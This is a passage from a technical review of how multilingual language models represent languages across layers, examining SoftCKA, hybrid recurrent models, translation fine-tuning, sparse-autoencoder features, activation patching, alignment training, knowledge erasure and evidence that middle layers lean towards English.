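Unlike linear CKA, SoftCKA measures distances from English tokens to French tokens, so both languages have to lie in the same space. Rotating the French vectors changes K₁₂ but not K₁₁ or K₂₂.

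For example, suppose a sentence has two tokens, with English vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and French vectors that start out the same. The table gives SoftCKA after various changes to the French vectors.

| Change to the French vectors | SoftCKA, σ = 1 | SoftCKA, σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| The two tokens swap places | 1 | 1 |
| Quarter turn | 0 | 0 |
| Shift by (0, 2) | 0.02 | 0.96 |

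After the quarter turn, every French token is equally far from both English tokens, so K₁₂ is zero once centred. Neither the turn nor the shift would change linear CKA. The turn always changes SoftCKA, but the effect of the shift depends on σ. If the shift v is at right angles to all the differences between tokens, as it is here, it multiplies the SoftCKA score by exp(−‖v‖²/σ²). A fall in SoftCKA near the output could therefore come partly from a growing language offset, which can't lower linear CKA.

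The second row points to a weakness. SoftCKA never checks whether a token is close to its own translation, as Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge. When σ is much larger than the distances between tokens, the centred entries become proportional to ordinary dot products, and the score for one sentence pair simplifies to

SoftCKA ≈ ⟨C₁, C₂⟩ / (‖C₁‖ · ‖C₂‖)

where C₁ and C₂ are the covariance matrices of the tokens in the two sentences, and ⟨C₁, C₂⟩ multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. A high score then means only that the tokens of both sentences spread out along the same directions, which could also be true of two unrelated sentences. A shuffled baseline would test this, but Bandarkar and colleagues don't report one. Longer sentences also count for more, because the number of entries in a table grows roughly with the square of the sentence length.

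With this index, they compared English with 13 languages, from French and Chinese to Bambara and Assamese, on sentences from FLORES. In ordinary decoders, SoftCKA rises smoothly towards the middle layers and declines in the last ones. They take the agreement with earlier research as support for the index, but note that a smooth curve can't prove the index measures the right thing. As with ANC, the profile is weaker evidence for the pattern because it was also used to help justify the index.

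### Jagged profiles in hybrid models

In standard (full) attention, each token can draw directly on every earlier token, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. A recurrent layer instead updates a fixed-size summary at each token, which takes much less computation for long texts. Many recent models are hybrids that place one full-attention layer after several recurrent ones. Bandarkar and colleagues compared four hybrids with the closest non-hybrid models they could find.

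| Hybrid | Counterpart | Recurrent layers per full-attention layer | How well the pair is matched | Languages less similar to English in the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-H-Micro | Granite-4.0-Micro | 9 | Same data recipe | 13 of 13 |
| Ring-mini-linear-2.0 | Ring-mini-2.0 | 4 | Same base model, one converted to a hybrid | 11 of 13 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | Released nine months apart | 10 of 13 |
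| OLMo-Hybrid | OLMo-3-7B | 3 | Same data, trained for comparison | Mixed |

In the hybrids, SoftCKA changes abruptly around the full-attention layers, typically rising before each one. The largest jump comes at the first full-attention layer in all four hybrids, and also in Ling-2.6-flash, a much larger hybrid with seven recurrent layers for each full-attention layer. The non-hybrid counterparts have no such jumps, and neither do OLMo-3 and Tiny Aya, which limit most attention layers to a window of recent tokens. Mixing layer types is therefore not enough to produce the jumps, which seem to depend on recurrence.

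It is less clear what happens at that first full-attention layer. Bandarkar and colleagues also calculated SoftCKA for what each attention block adds to the hidden states. What the first full-attention block adds is much more similar across languages than what the blocks around it add in Qwen3.5, OLMo-Hybrid and Granite-H, but much less similar in Ring and Ling. The researchers call this change an "event" because they can't say which direction is typical. Ring and Ling use the same type of recurrent layer, which the other three models don't have, so the direction may depend on the type of recurrence.

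A separate measurement makes it unlikely that the event is an artefact of SoftCKA. The Qwen and Ring models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small feed-forward networks and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Bandarkar and colleagues measured how differently the router assigns the tokens of a sentence and those of its translation to these networks. The difference starts to shrink in the first layers of the non-hybrid models, but in the hybrids it stays fairly flat through the first recurrent layers and shrinks only after the first full-attention layer.

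The lower similarity in hybrids is harder to interpret. Bandarkar and colleagues explicitly don't claim it is harmful, and they allow that recurrent models might need less similarity for the same transfer, though they think this unlikely. On standard benchmarks, they found no consistent difference between hybrids and their counterparts in how far other languages lag behind English. The model pairs also limit what can be concluded. The OLMo pair is the best controlled, but its result is mixed and its developers excluded multilingual text from training. The Granite hybrid has fewer units per layer than its counterpart and no position information in its attention layers. Because SoftCKA depends on distances relative to σ, a model with larger hidden states can score lower unless σ is adjusted to match.

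Bandarkar and colleagues then tested whether the position of the first full-attention layer affects learning. They turned Qwen3-4B into a hybrid by replacing three quarters of its attention layers with recurrent ones, then trained it on a billion tokens in 27 languages to reproduce the original model's predictions. They compared the usual order, in which full attention comes last in each block of four layers, with four others, all with full attention in the first layer.

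All four alternatives reached the usual order's final loss after about 40% of the training. At the end, their loss on new text was 0.045 to 0.050 above the original model's, compared with 0.071 for the usual order. In a repeat of the test on a Granite model, starting each block with full attention cut the gap from 0.042 to 0.020. The largest gains were in Telugu, Malayalam, Tamil, Burmese and Khmer.

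None of these five languages uses the Latin alphabet, and Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that the first layer matters because it helps assemble word pieces into words. This would fit the tokenizer experiment by von Rad and colleagues, where translations became easy to match at an earlier layer when the tokenizer split words into fewer pieces. Perhaps similarity between languages can rise only once a model has assembled the words. But the hybrid experiment measured prediction, not similarity, and English improved too. The original model also had full attention in its first layer, so replacing that layer may simply do more damage than replacing a later one.

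### The last layer of translation models

If similarity falls near the output because the model has to produce words in a particular language, the fall should be largest where the output languages differ. Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026) partly test this with linear CKA in *One Model to Translate Them All?*. They fine-tuned eight copies of Qwen-2.5-3B, a decoder with 36 layers, each on 5 to 10 million sentence pairs. Four copies translate from English into Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu, and the other four translate from those languages into English.

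A decoder reads the source sentence and its translation as one sequence, so Gain and colleagues averaged the hidden states over each part separately. They then compared each checkpoint with the other three for the same direction, and with the original model. The table shows their CKA scores averaged over the four languages.

| Comparison | Text | Layer 34 | Layer 35 | Layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
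| Between checkpoints, from English | English source | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Between checkpoints, from English | Translation | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Between checkpoints, into English | Source in an Indian language | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Between checkpoints, into English | English translation | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| With the original model, from English | Translation | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.21 |

At layer 36 of the models that translate from English, CKA between checkpoints is above 0.95 on the source text for every language. On the translations, it is about 0.25 for Hindi and Bengali, 0.12 for Tamil and 0.10 for Telugu. When all the checkpoints produce English, it stays at 0.78 or higher. The sharp drop therefore occurs only when the models write in different languages, as the word-prediction explanation would lead one to expect. (The published averages for layers 28 to 36 put CKA on the English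 source at 0.83, which is hard to reconcile with the scores for the last three layers.)

However, these scores compare separate checkpoints, whereas a layer profile of mBERT compares two languages inside one model. In the last row of the table, the original model and a fine-tuned checkpoint process the same text in the same language, and CKA still falls to 0.21. Training a model to translate into one language can evidently rearrange its last layer almost completely. The 0.18 between checkpoints could come largely from this rearrangement.

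The high score on the source text is also less informative than it looks, because no later layer uses the output of layer 36. At the source words, that output can only serve to predict the next source word, which a translation model doesn't need to do. The drop after layer 35 may also be sudden partly because widely used software records the last hidden state after a final normalisation that isn't applied to the earlier ones.

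Gain and colleagues also changed the last layers directly. They first merged the four models that translate from English by combining their weights. The best merged model averaged 3.6 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 score for overlap with a reference translation, compared with 18.2 for the separate models. Restoring the last five layers from the separate model for the output language raised the score to 7.2, while restoring five random lower layers raised it only to 4.2. The last layers therefore hold more of what is specific to the output language. But restoring them recovered less than half of the lost quality, so much of the conflict between the models must lie below the layers where CKA drops most.

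## Whether the middle layers hold features shared across languages

When researchers write that the middle layers contain shared representations, they may mean any of three things. A model might arrange sentences in the same pattern in two languages, which CKA measures. It might put a sentence and its translation at the same coordinates, which ANC and sentence matching test. Or its later layers might use the same features whatever the input language. Only the third would mean that the features are language-neutral. Testing it requires an intervention, which means changing the model's hidden states or weights and recording how its output changes.

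### Similar vectors without shared processing

A high CKA between two languages doesn't guarantee that the model represents them in the same coordinates or processes them in the same way. For example, a network that combines an English-only model with a French-only model can have a high CKA between the two languages even though no unit is active for both.

A model can represent two languages with nearly the same unit values and still process them differently. For example, in a layer of 100 units, the first 98 could take the same values for every sentence and its translation. Unit 99 could indicate the past tense in English and always be zero in French, while unit 100 does the reverse. Average neuron-wise correlation (ANC) would be 0.98, counting a constant unit as uncorrelated, and sentence matching would almost never fail. But if the layers above read tense only from the last two units,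 the model would handle tense separately in each language. Setting unit 99 to zero would damage English verbs and leave French ones intact, and neither ANC nor sentence matching would detect this.

A real model could easily represent two languages similarly in a layer without using that similarity, because information from earlier layers can stay in the residual stream after the last layer that uses it.

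Nor does shared processing require a high CKA, since the NormFormer encoder transfers well with a CKA near zero.

### Removing the language offset

In mBERT and XLM-R, translations already lie fairly close together, and removing the language offset brings them closer. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, calculated each language's average vector from Wikipedia text and subtracted it from every sentence vector in that language. They then searched for each sentence's translation among 3,000 candidates, in all 30 directions between six languages. For comparison, they fitted a linear map from each language to English on 500 to 3,000 translated sentences. The table gives the share of correct matches with mean pooling.

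| Vectors compared | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.6% | 88.3% |
| Language offset removed | 83.8% | 92.3% |
| Fitted linear map | 98.3% | 99.6% |

Matching worked best at layer 8 in both models, about where Del and Fishel found the peak in CKA. Removing the offset eliminated roughly 30% of the errors, and the linear map eliminated most of the rest. Because a linear map can also rotate and stretch the vectors, the languages must differ by more than an offset.

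However, sentence matching is a coarse test of meaning. Libovický and colleagues also compared English sentences with their machine translations into German to see whether closer vectors meant better translations. After they removed the offset, cosine similarity had almost no correlation with the amount of correction a translation needed (0.005 in mBERT and 0.001 in XLM-R). A regression trained on the same vectors reached correlations of 0.42 and 0.43, so the vectors contain relevant information. But most of this correlation came from differences in how hard the sentences were to translate, since a regression given only the English sentence already reached 0.36 and 0.39. The coordinates that two languages share may therefore reflect a sentence's topic more than its exact meaning.

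A linear classifier could still usually identify the language after the offset was subtracted. Choosing among 73 languages, it was right 96.0% of the time on mBERT's original vectors and 85.3% of the time after the subtraction. The figures for XLM-R are similar.

The 85.3% accuracy is puzzling. If equally large groups have the same average, a linear classifier trained in the standard way can't learn to tell them apart, because the best it can do is give every group the same probability. Accuracy did fall to chance, 2.3%, when Libovický and colleagues repeated the test on word vectors that don't depend on context. The averages they subtracted from mBERT's vectors may not have exactly matched those of the classifier's training data. The 85.3% is therefore weak evidence that much language information lies outside the offset.

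### How language and content can coexist

A vector can contain both the language of a sentence and its content without either interfering with the other, provided they occupy different directions. Write the hidden state as h = c + ℓ, where c depends on the content and ℓ on the language. A later layer that reads the content multiplies h by some weights w:

w·h = w·c + w·ℓ

If w is at right angles to ℓ, the last term is zero and the result is the same in every language. Other weights, at right angles to the content directions, can give a result that depends only on the language. In the four-sentence example, the English classifier used only the first coordinate, so shifting the French vectors by (10, 0) made half its answers wrong, but shifting them by (0, 10) would not change any of its answers.

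A 768-unit layer has room for features shared across languages even if each language has its own average activation. The averages of 88 languages can differ from one another in at most 87 independent directions, which leaves at least 681 in which they all agree.

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, looked for features shared across 88 languages in the 12-layer version of XLM-R. For each language, they took about 262,000 token vectors per layer and found the directions in which these varied most. For the median language, only 335 of the 768 directions covered most of the variance.

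They then took one layer at a time, deleted everything in a language's token vectors outside a chosen set of directions, and measured how well the model could still fill in missing words. Keeping only the language's own directions did little harm, while substituting another language's average vector and directions did a lot. When they kept the original average and borrowed only the other language's directions in the middle layers, predictions were only moderately worse than with the language's own directions. The directions that matter for French are thus largely sufficient for processing English in these layers.

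A direct comparison of how the vectors vary led to the same conclusion. In layers 6 to 11, the average difference between two languages was no larger than the effect of rotating one language's vectors by five degrees, or of stretching and shrinking their axes by a factor of 1.6. For Spanish and Chinese at layer 8, the difference was equivalent to a rotation of two degrees.

These comparisons use no translations, so they can't show that the same content lies in the same direction in both languages. They would not detect the quarter turn in the four-sentence example. Parts of speech provide better evidence. Chang and colleagues searched for directions that separate nouns, verbs and adjectives in a pooled set of languages, and found that words from different languages fell into the same groups. The model must have learned these groups without labels, because its input doesn't mark parts of speech.

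Other directions separate the languages, roughly by family, and a vector's position along them hardly changes between layers 5 and 9. To test whether XLM-R uses this information, Chang and colleagues moved the vectors of one language to the average of another and replaced whatever lay outside the second language's directions. Averaged over layers and language pairs, the share of predicted tokens in the second language's vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%, while the share in the original language's vocabulary fell from 75% to 21%. The initial 10% comes from tokens that both vocabularies contain. The result agrees with earlier experiments by Liu and colleagues, who made mBERT produce Chinese by adding a language offset. Chang and colleagues measured only whether tokens belonged to the right language, so their result can't show whether the content of the sentence survived.

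### Grammatical features in two decoders

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested individual features, such as plural number or past tense. They studied Llama-3-8B, a decoder trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, a model designed for 23 languages.

Single units make poor candidates for such features, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

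x ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Each v is a direction, each f is the strength of that feature in the current hidden state, and b is a constant. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing x accurately and penalises it for using many features at once, so most of the f values are zero. The dictionary has eight times as many features as the layer has units, so it can give separate features to things that share a unit.

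They trained an autoencoder on layer 16 of each model, then worked in three steps.

1. For every combination of language and grammatical concept, they trained a classifier, or probe, to detect the concept from the hidden states.
2. They estimated how much each feature influenced the probe, and kept the 32 most influential.
3. They compared these sets across languages.

The sets overlapped by up to 50%, measured as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. One feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages that mark it. The overlap was about the same in both models, so it doesn't seem to require training on a deliberate balance of languages.

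Part of the overlap might come from features that matter for grammar in general. Brinkmann and colleagues also found that different concepts shared 13.9% of their multilingual features on average. Masculine gender and singular number shared 40.6%, perhaps because many languages mark both with a single ending. The autoencoder's training may also have favoured shared features. It learned its dictionary from mostly English text, which was unlikely to produce a feature that occurs only in, say, Turkish.

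Removing every feature that ranked among the top 32 in at least two languages lowered the accuracy of Llama's probes to 61%, which the paper describes as near chance. Removing only the quarter of these features shared by the most languages lowered it to 64%, so a few very general features evidently account for most of the drop. But the probes are not part of the model. They show that a classifier can find grammatical number at the same coordinates in many languages, not that the model uses those coordinates.

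Only the last experiment tests the model's behavior. Brinkmann and colleagues had Llama translate sentences among English, French, German and Turkish while they fixed one multilingual feature at an unusually high or low value. This often changed a translation from present to past tense, or a pronoun from masculine to feminine, and rarely altered other grammatical properties. The layers above must therefore use that feature similarly when the model produces different languages.

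However, the researchers had to choose the features by hand and tune the values for each concept and language. The values often had to exceed any that occur naturally, and the model sometimes produced nonsense. Brinkmann and colleagues also observed informally that some features with a large effect on a probe seemed to have little effect on the model's own text. This would mean that languages can share a representation that the model makes little use of when it generates text.

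### Moving a concept between translation prompts

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested whether a concept can be separated from the language it is expressed in. They used activation patching, as in the experiment on capital cities, but within a single model, so they didn't need to fit a rotation.

They first gave Llama 2 7B two prompts, each with five worked examples of translating a word. One prompt asked for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the other for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the end of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. The model's most likely answer depended on the layer:

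| Layer of the copied state | Answer to the second prompt |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 16–31 | "Book" in Italian |

At this position, the model determines the output language a few layers before it represents the concept. Copying a state from the layers in between changes the language but not the concept.

This result still has two possible explanations. The model might represent "book" the same way whatever the input language, or it might represent the German "Buch" in a way specific to German and then apply a German-to-Italian procedure. To distinguish these, Dumas and colleagues took the hidden states at the word itself from five prompts with different input and output languages, averaged them, and used the average in place of the French word's hidden states. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average should be a confusing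 mixture. But the correct Chinese word became more likely than when they copied the state from a single prompt.

In a control, averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages didn't help, so the gain came from combining languages and not just from smoothing out differences between prompts. Dumas and colleagues found the same improvement in five other decoders with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including Aya. When they had Llama define the averaged concept, its definitions were at least as close to those in a multilingual dictionary as those it wrote when given the word itself.

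The experiment doesn't show that the shared concept is specifically in the middle layers. Dumas and colleagues replaced the word's hidden states from a chosen layer onward, and this worked for any starting layer up to 15. After that, the model has apparently already copied the necessary information from the word to the end of the prompt. The test also covers only simple nouns for things people can draw, which probably vary less between languages than most words.

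This experiment and the one on grammatical features both used decoders, so they don't establish that mBERT or XLM-R use shared features. Interventions on the encoders have mostly changed something broader than a single concept. Chang and colleagues changed the language of XLM-R's predictions, Gonen and colleagues removed language information from mBERT, and Muller and colleagues reset whole layers. For individual grammatical concepts, Brinkmann and colleagues cite a study by Stańczak and colleagues, which found that probes for different languages often rely on the same units in mBERT and XLM-R, but this is again evidence from probes, not interventions. A closer counterpart to the decoder experiments would be to replace the hidden state of a French noun in mBERT with that of a different noun from an English sentence, then check whether the French words that the model fills in change to fit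 the new noun.

### Training the middle layers to be more similar

If similarity in the middle layers causes transfer, increasing it should improve transfer. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested this on two decoder models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). They first measured sentence matching between 35 languages, in all 1,190 directions, at every layer. Matching was most accurate in the middle layers, but average accuracy stayed below 50% even there. Languages with better matching also had better transfer after fine-tuning, with correlations of 0.56 in Llama and 0.70 in Qwen.

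They then alternated two kinds of training step. One taught the model its task, and the other made translations more similar at the middle layer. For a sentence s with translation t, the second kind minimises

−log [ exp(sim(s, t)) / Σᵥ exp(sim(s, v)) ]

where sim is the cosine similarity between mean-pooled hidden states and v runs over all the candidate translations in the batch. The loss falls when s moves closer to its own translation or further from the others.

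One task was slot filling, or marking details such as times and places in a spoken command. The models learned it in five languages, and Liu and Niehues tested them in 15 others. The second task was translation, with three languages absent from the training data. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the combined training. Matching is averaged over layers and languages. Transfer is measured by F1 for slot filling and by COMET, an automatic score of translation quality, for translation out of English.

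| Model and task | Matching, before → after | Transfer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, slot filling | 39.4% → 73.2% | 60.2 → 61.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, slot filling | 20.9% → 20.5% | 53.5 → 55.3 |
| Llama 3, translation | 55.3% → 84.5% | 79.6 → 80.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, translation | 38.8% → 75.6% | 76.9 → 76.9 |

(The matching scores in the two translation rows may be too high, because the test sentences overlap with the training data.)

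Transfer improved in three of the four cases, which supports this kind of training as a practical method but is much weaker evidence that similarity caused the improvement. Qwen improved at slot filling without improving at matching, and its translation out of English stayed the same even though its matching nearly doubled. The extra training also exposed the models to more text in languages where they were weak. Most of the gain in slot filling was in the five low-resource languages included in that text, while the other ten gained 0.4 points on average. Training on the same sentences with mismatched translations would show how much the alignment contributes.

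Applying the extra loss at the middle layer did not give the best result on every task. In Llama, applying it at layer 8 lowered the slot-filling score for new languages to 58.0, while applying it at layer 32, the last one, raised the score to 62.0, slightly more than at layer 16. For translation, layer 16 did best. Liu and Niehues prefer the middle layer because its gains were more even across languages and it also improved matching in the layers below.

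### Erasing knowledge through three languages

*Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) uses CKA to help choose which layer to change, aiming to remove dangerous knowledge from a model in every language while training on only a few. A layer qualifies if its CKA is above the model's average and a second score is low. The second score is the average cosine similarity between unrelated sentences in the same language, minus the average between unrelated sentences in different languages.

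The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on questions about chemistry, history and law, with chemistry standing in for dangerous knowledge. They then changed one layer so that chemistry questions in English, Spanish and Portuguese led to a fixed random vector, while history and law questions in those languages kept their old hidden states. They also tested the model in German, French, Hindi and Italian, which they had not used when changing the layer. The table shows the model's average accuracy for each group of languages.

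| Layer changed | Chemistry, other four languages | History and law, three training languages | History and law, other four languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 69.3% | 51.5% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 47.3% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 61.7% | 31.8% |
| 9 | 1.0% | 65.3% | 46.8% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 67.3% | 49.8% |
| 30 | 71.5% | 69.3% | 51.5% |

Protecting knowledge of history and law in three languages also protected it in the other four at layer 16, but not at layer 2. This is what one would expect if the four languages depend on their own features near the input and on shared features in the middle. The spread of erasure to the other languages doesn't show that the middle layers are special, because it spreads just as well from layer 2 as from layer 16.

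The failure at layer 30 is weak evidence about whether languages share features. Chemistry scores hardly changed there in English either, so a lack of shared features can't be the reason. More likely, the model has already retrieved the answer by then, as the researchers suggest.

CKA's contribution is also doubtful. The two criteria select layers 8 to 23 in Llama, half the model, and a further rule picks layer 9, which did slightly worse than layer 16. In Qwen 2.5, the selected layer left chemistry accuracy at 15.8%. In BLOOM, it preserved history and law barely better than a layer near the input, at 6.4% against 6.0%. With another erasure method, a layer near the input of Llama did almost as well as layer 9. Choosing a layer halfway up the model would be a useful comparison.

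The near-zero chemistry scores may partly reflect a failure to answer in the expected form rather than forgetting. These questions normally have four options, so a model that had only forgotten the chemistry should still get about 25% by guessing. Llama scored only 3% to 12% even before fine-tuning, which suggests that the scoring also depends on the form of the answer. But the probability of the correct answer inside the network also dropped, from about 29% to 1.5% in English, so the change isn't limited to the wording of the output.

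### The case that the middle layers lean towards English

Shared features aren't necessarily neutral between languages. A model trained mostly on English could convert every language into something close to English, and CKA in its middle layers would be as high as if the features were neutral.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, looked for a detour through English in Llama 2, whose training text is 89.7% English. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final prediction step to the hidden states of earlier layers. Each prompt had a single obvious answer. For example, the model had to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese. At every layer, they measured the probabilities of the Chinese word for "flower" and the English word.

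In the 80-layer version, neither word has a noticeable probability in the first 40 layers. The English word dominates from layer 41 to 70, and the Chinese one from layer 71 on. The same sequence appears in the smaller versions, and also when the prompt asks the model to complete a Chinese definition, which requires no translation.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama's middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because of the training data. They don't conclude that Llama translates into English words. The lens picks up only the part of a hidden state that lines up with the vocabulary's output vectors. This part is small until about layer 70, and the rest of the hidden state can still affect later layers.

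The patching results fit this interpretation, but they don't show how language-neutral the concepts are. If the German, Dutch and Russian words for "book" all produce vectors near the one for the English word, the average of those vectors will be near it too. The improvement Dumas and colleagues found is therefore evidence against separate concepts for each language, but it is equally compatible with neutral concepts and English-leaning ones.

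Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that models depend more strongly on English. They let four larger decoders write freely in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin and counted how often the English equivalent of a word appeared in the logit lens before the model produced the word itself. In Mandarin, this happened for 71% of words in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya 23. It was common for nouns and verbs but, in Llama and Aya, rare for function words such as prepositions and articles.

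These percentages would be easier to interpret alongside a count for a third language. If Spanish equivalents also often appear while a model writes Dutch, the lens may be detecting a concept whose representation is close to the words for it in several languages.

In a second experiment, which doesn't use the lens, Schut and colleagues computed steering vectors from example sentences in each language. Adding one of these vectors to a model's hidden states pushes the model towards a topic. Vectors from English sentences worked best, even compared with vectors from the language the model was writing in. They argue that the source language shouldn't matter in a truly universal space. But the vectors from different languages were also fairly similar to each other, and English may give a cleaner estimate of the same direction because the models process English better.

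Their third experiment suggests that hidden states have separate components for language and content. They mixed the hidden states for "the capital of Canada" in English and in another language, in varying proportions. The answers stayed about as accurate as in the two languages separately, while the language of the answer changed with the mixture, though the models favoured English.

A feature can therefore be shared across languages and still favour one of them. A direction for "animal" that works in every language, but works best when estimated from English, still lets the later layers reuse what they learned from English text. How strongly the middle layers favour English also varies by model. Aya, which covers the most languages of the four, had the lowest share of English words in the lens. But the number of languages can't explain why Mixtral had a higher share than Llama in French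 and German, which both models were trained on. XLM-R was trained on a balanced mix of about 100 languages, so results from mostly English decoders are a poor guide to how strongly its middle layers favour English.
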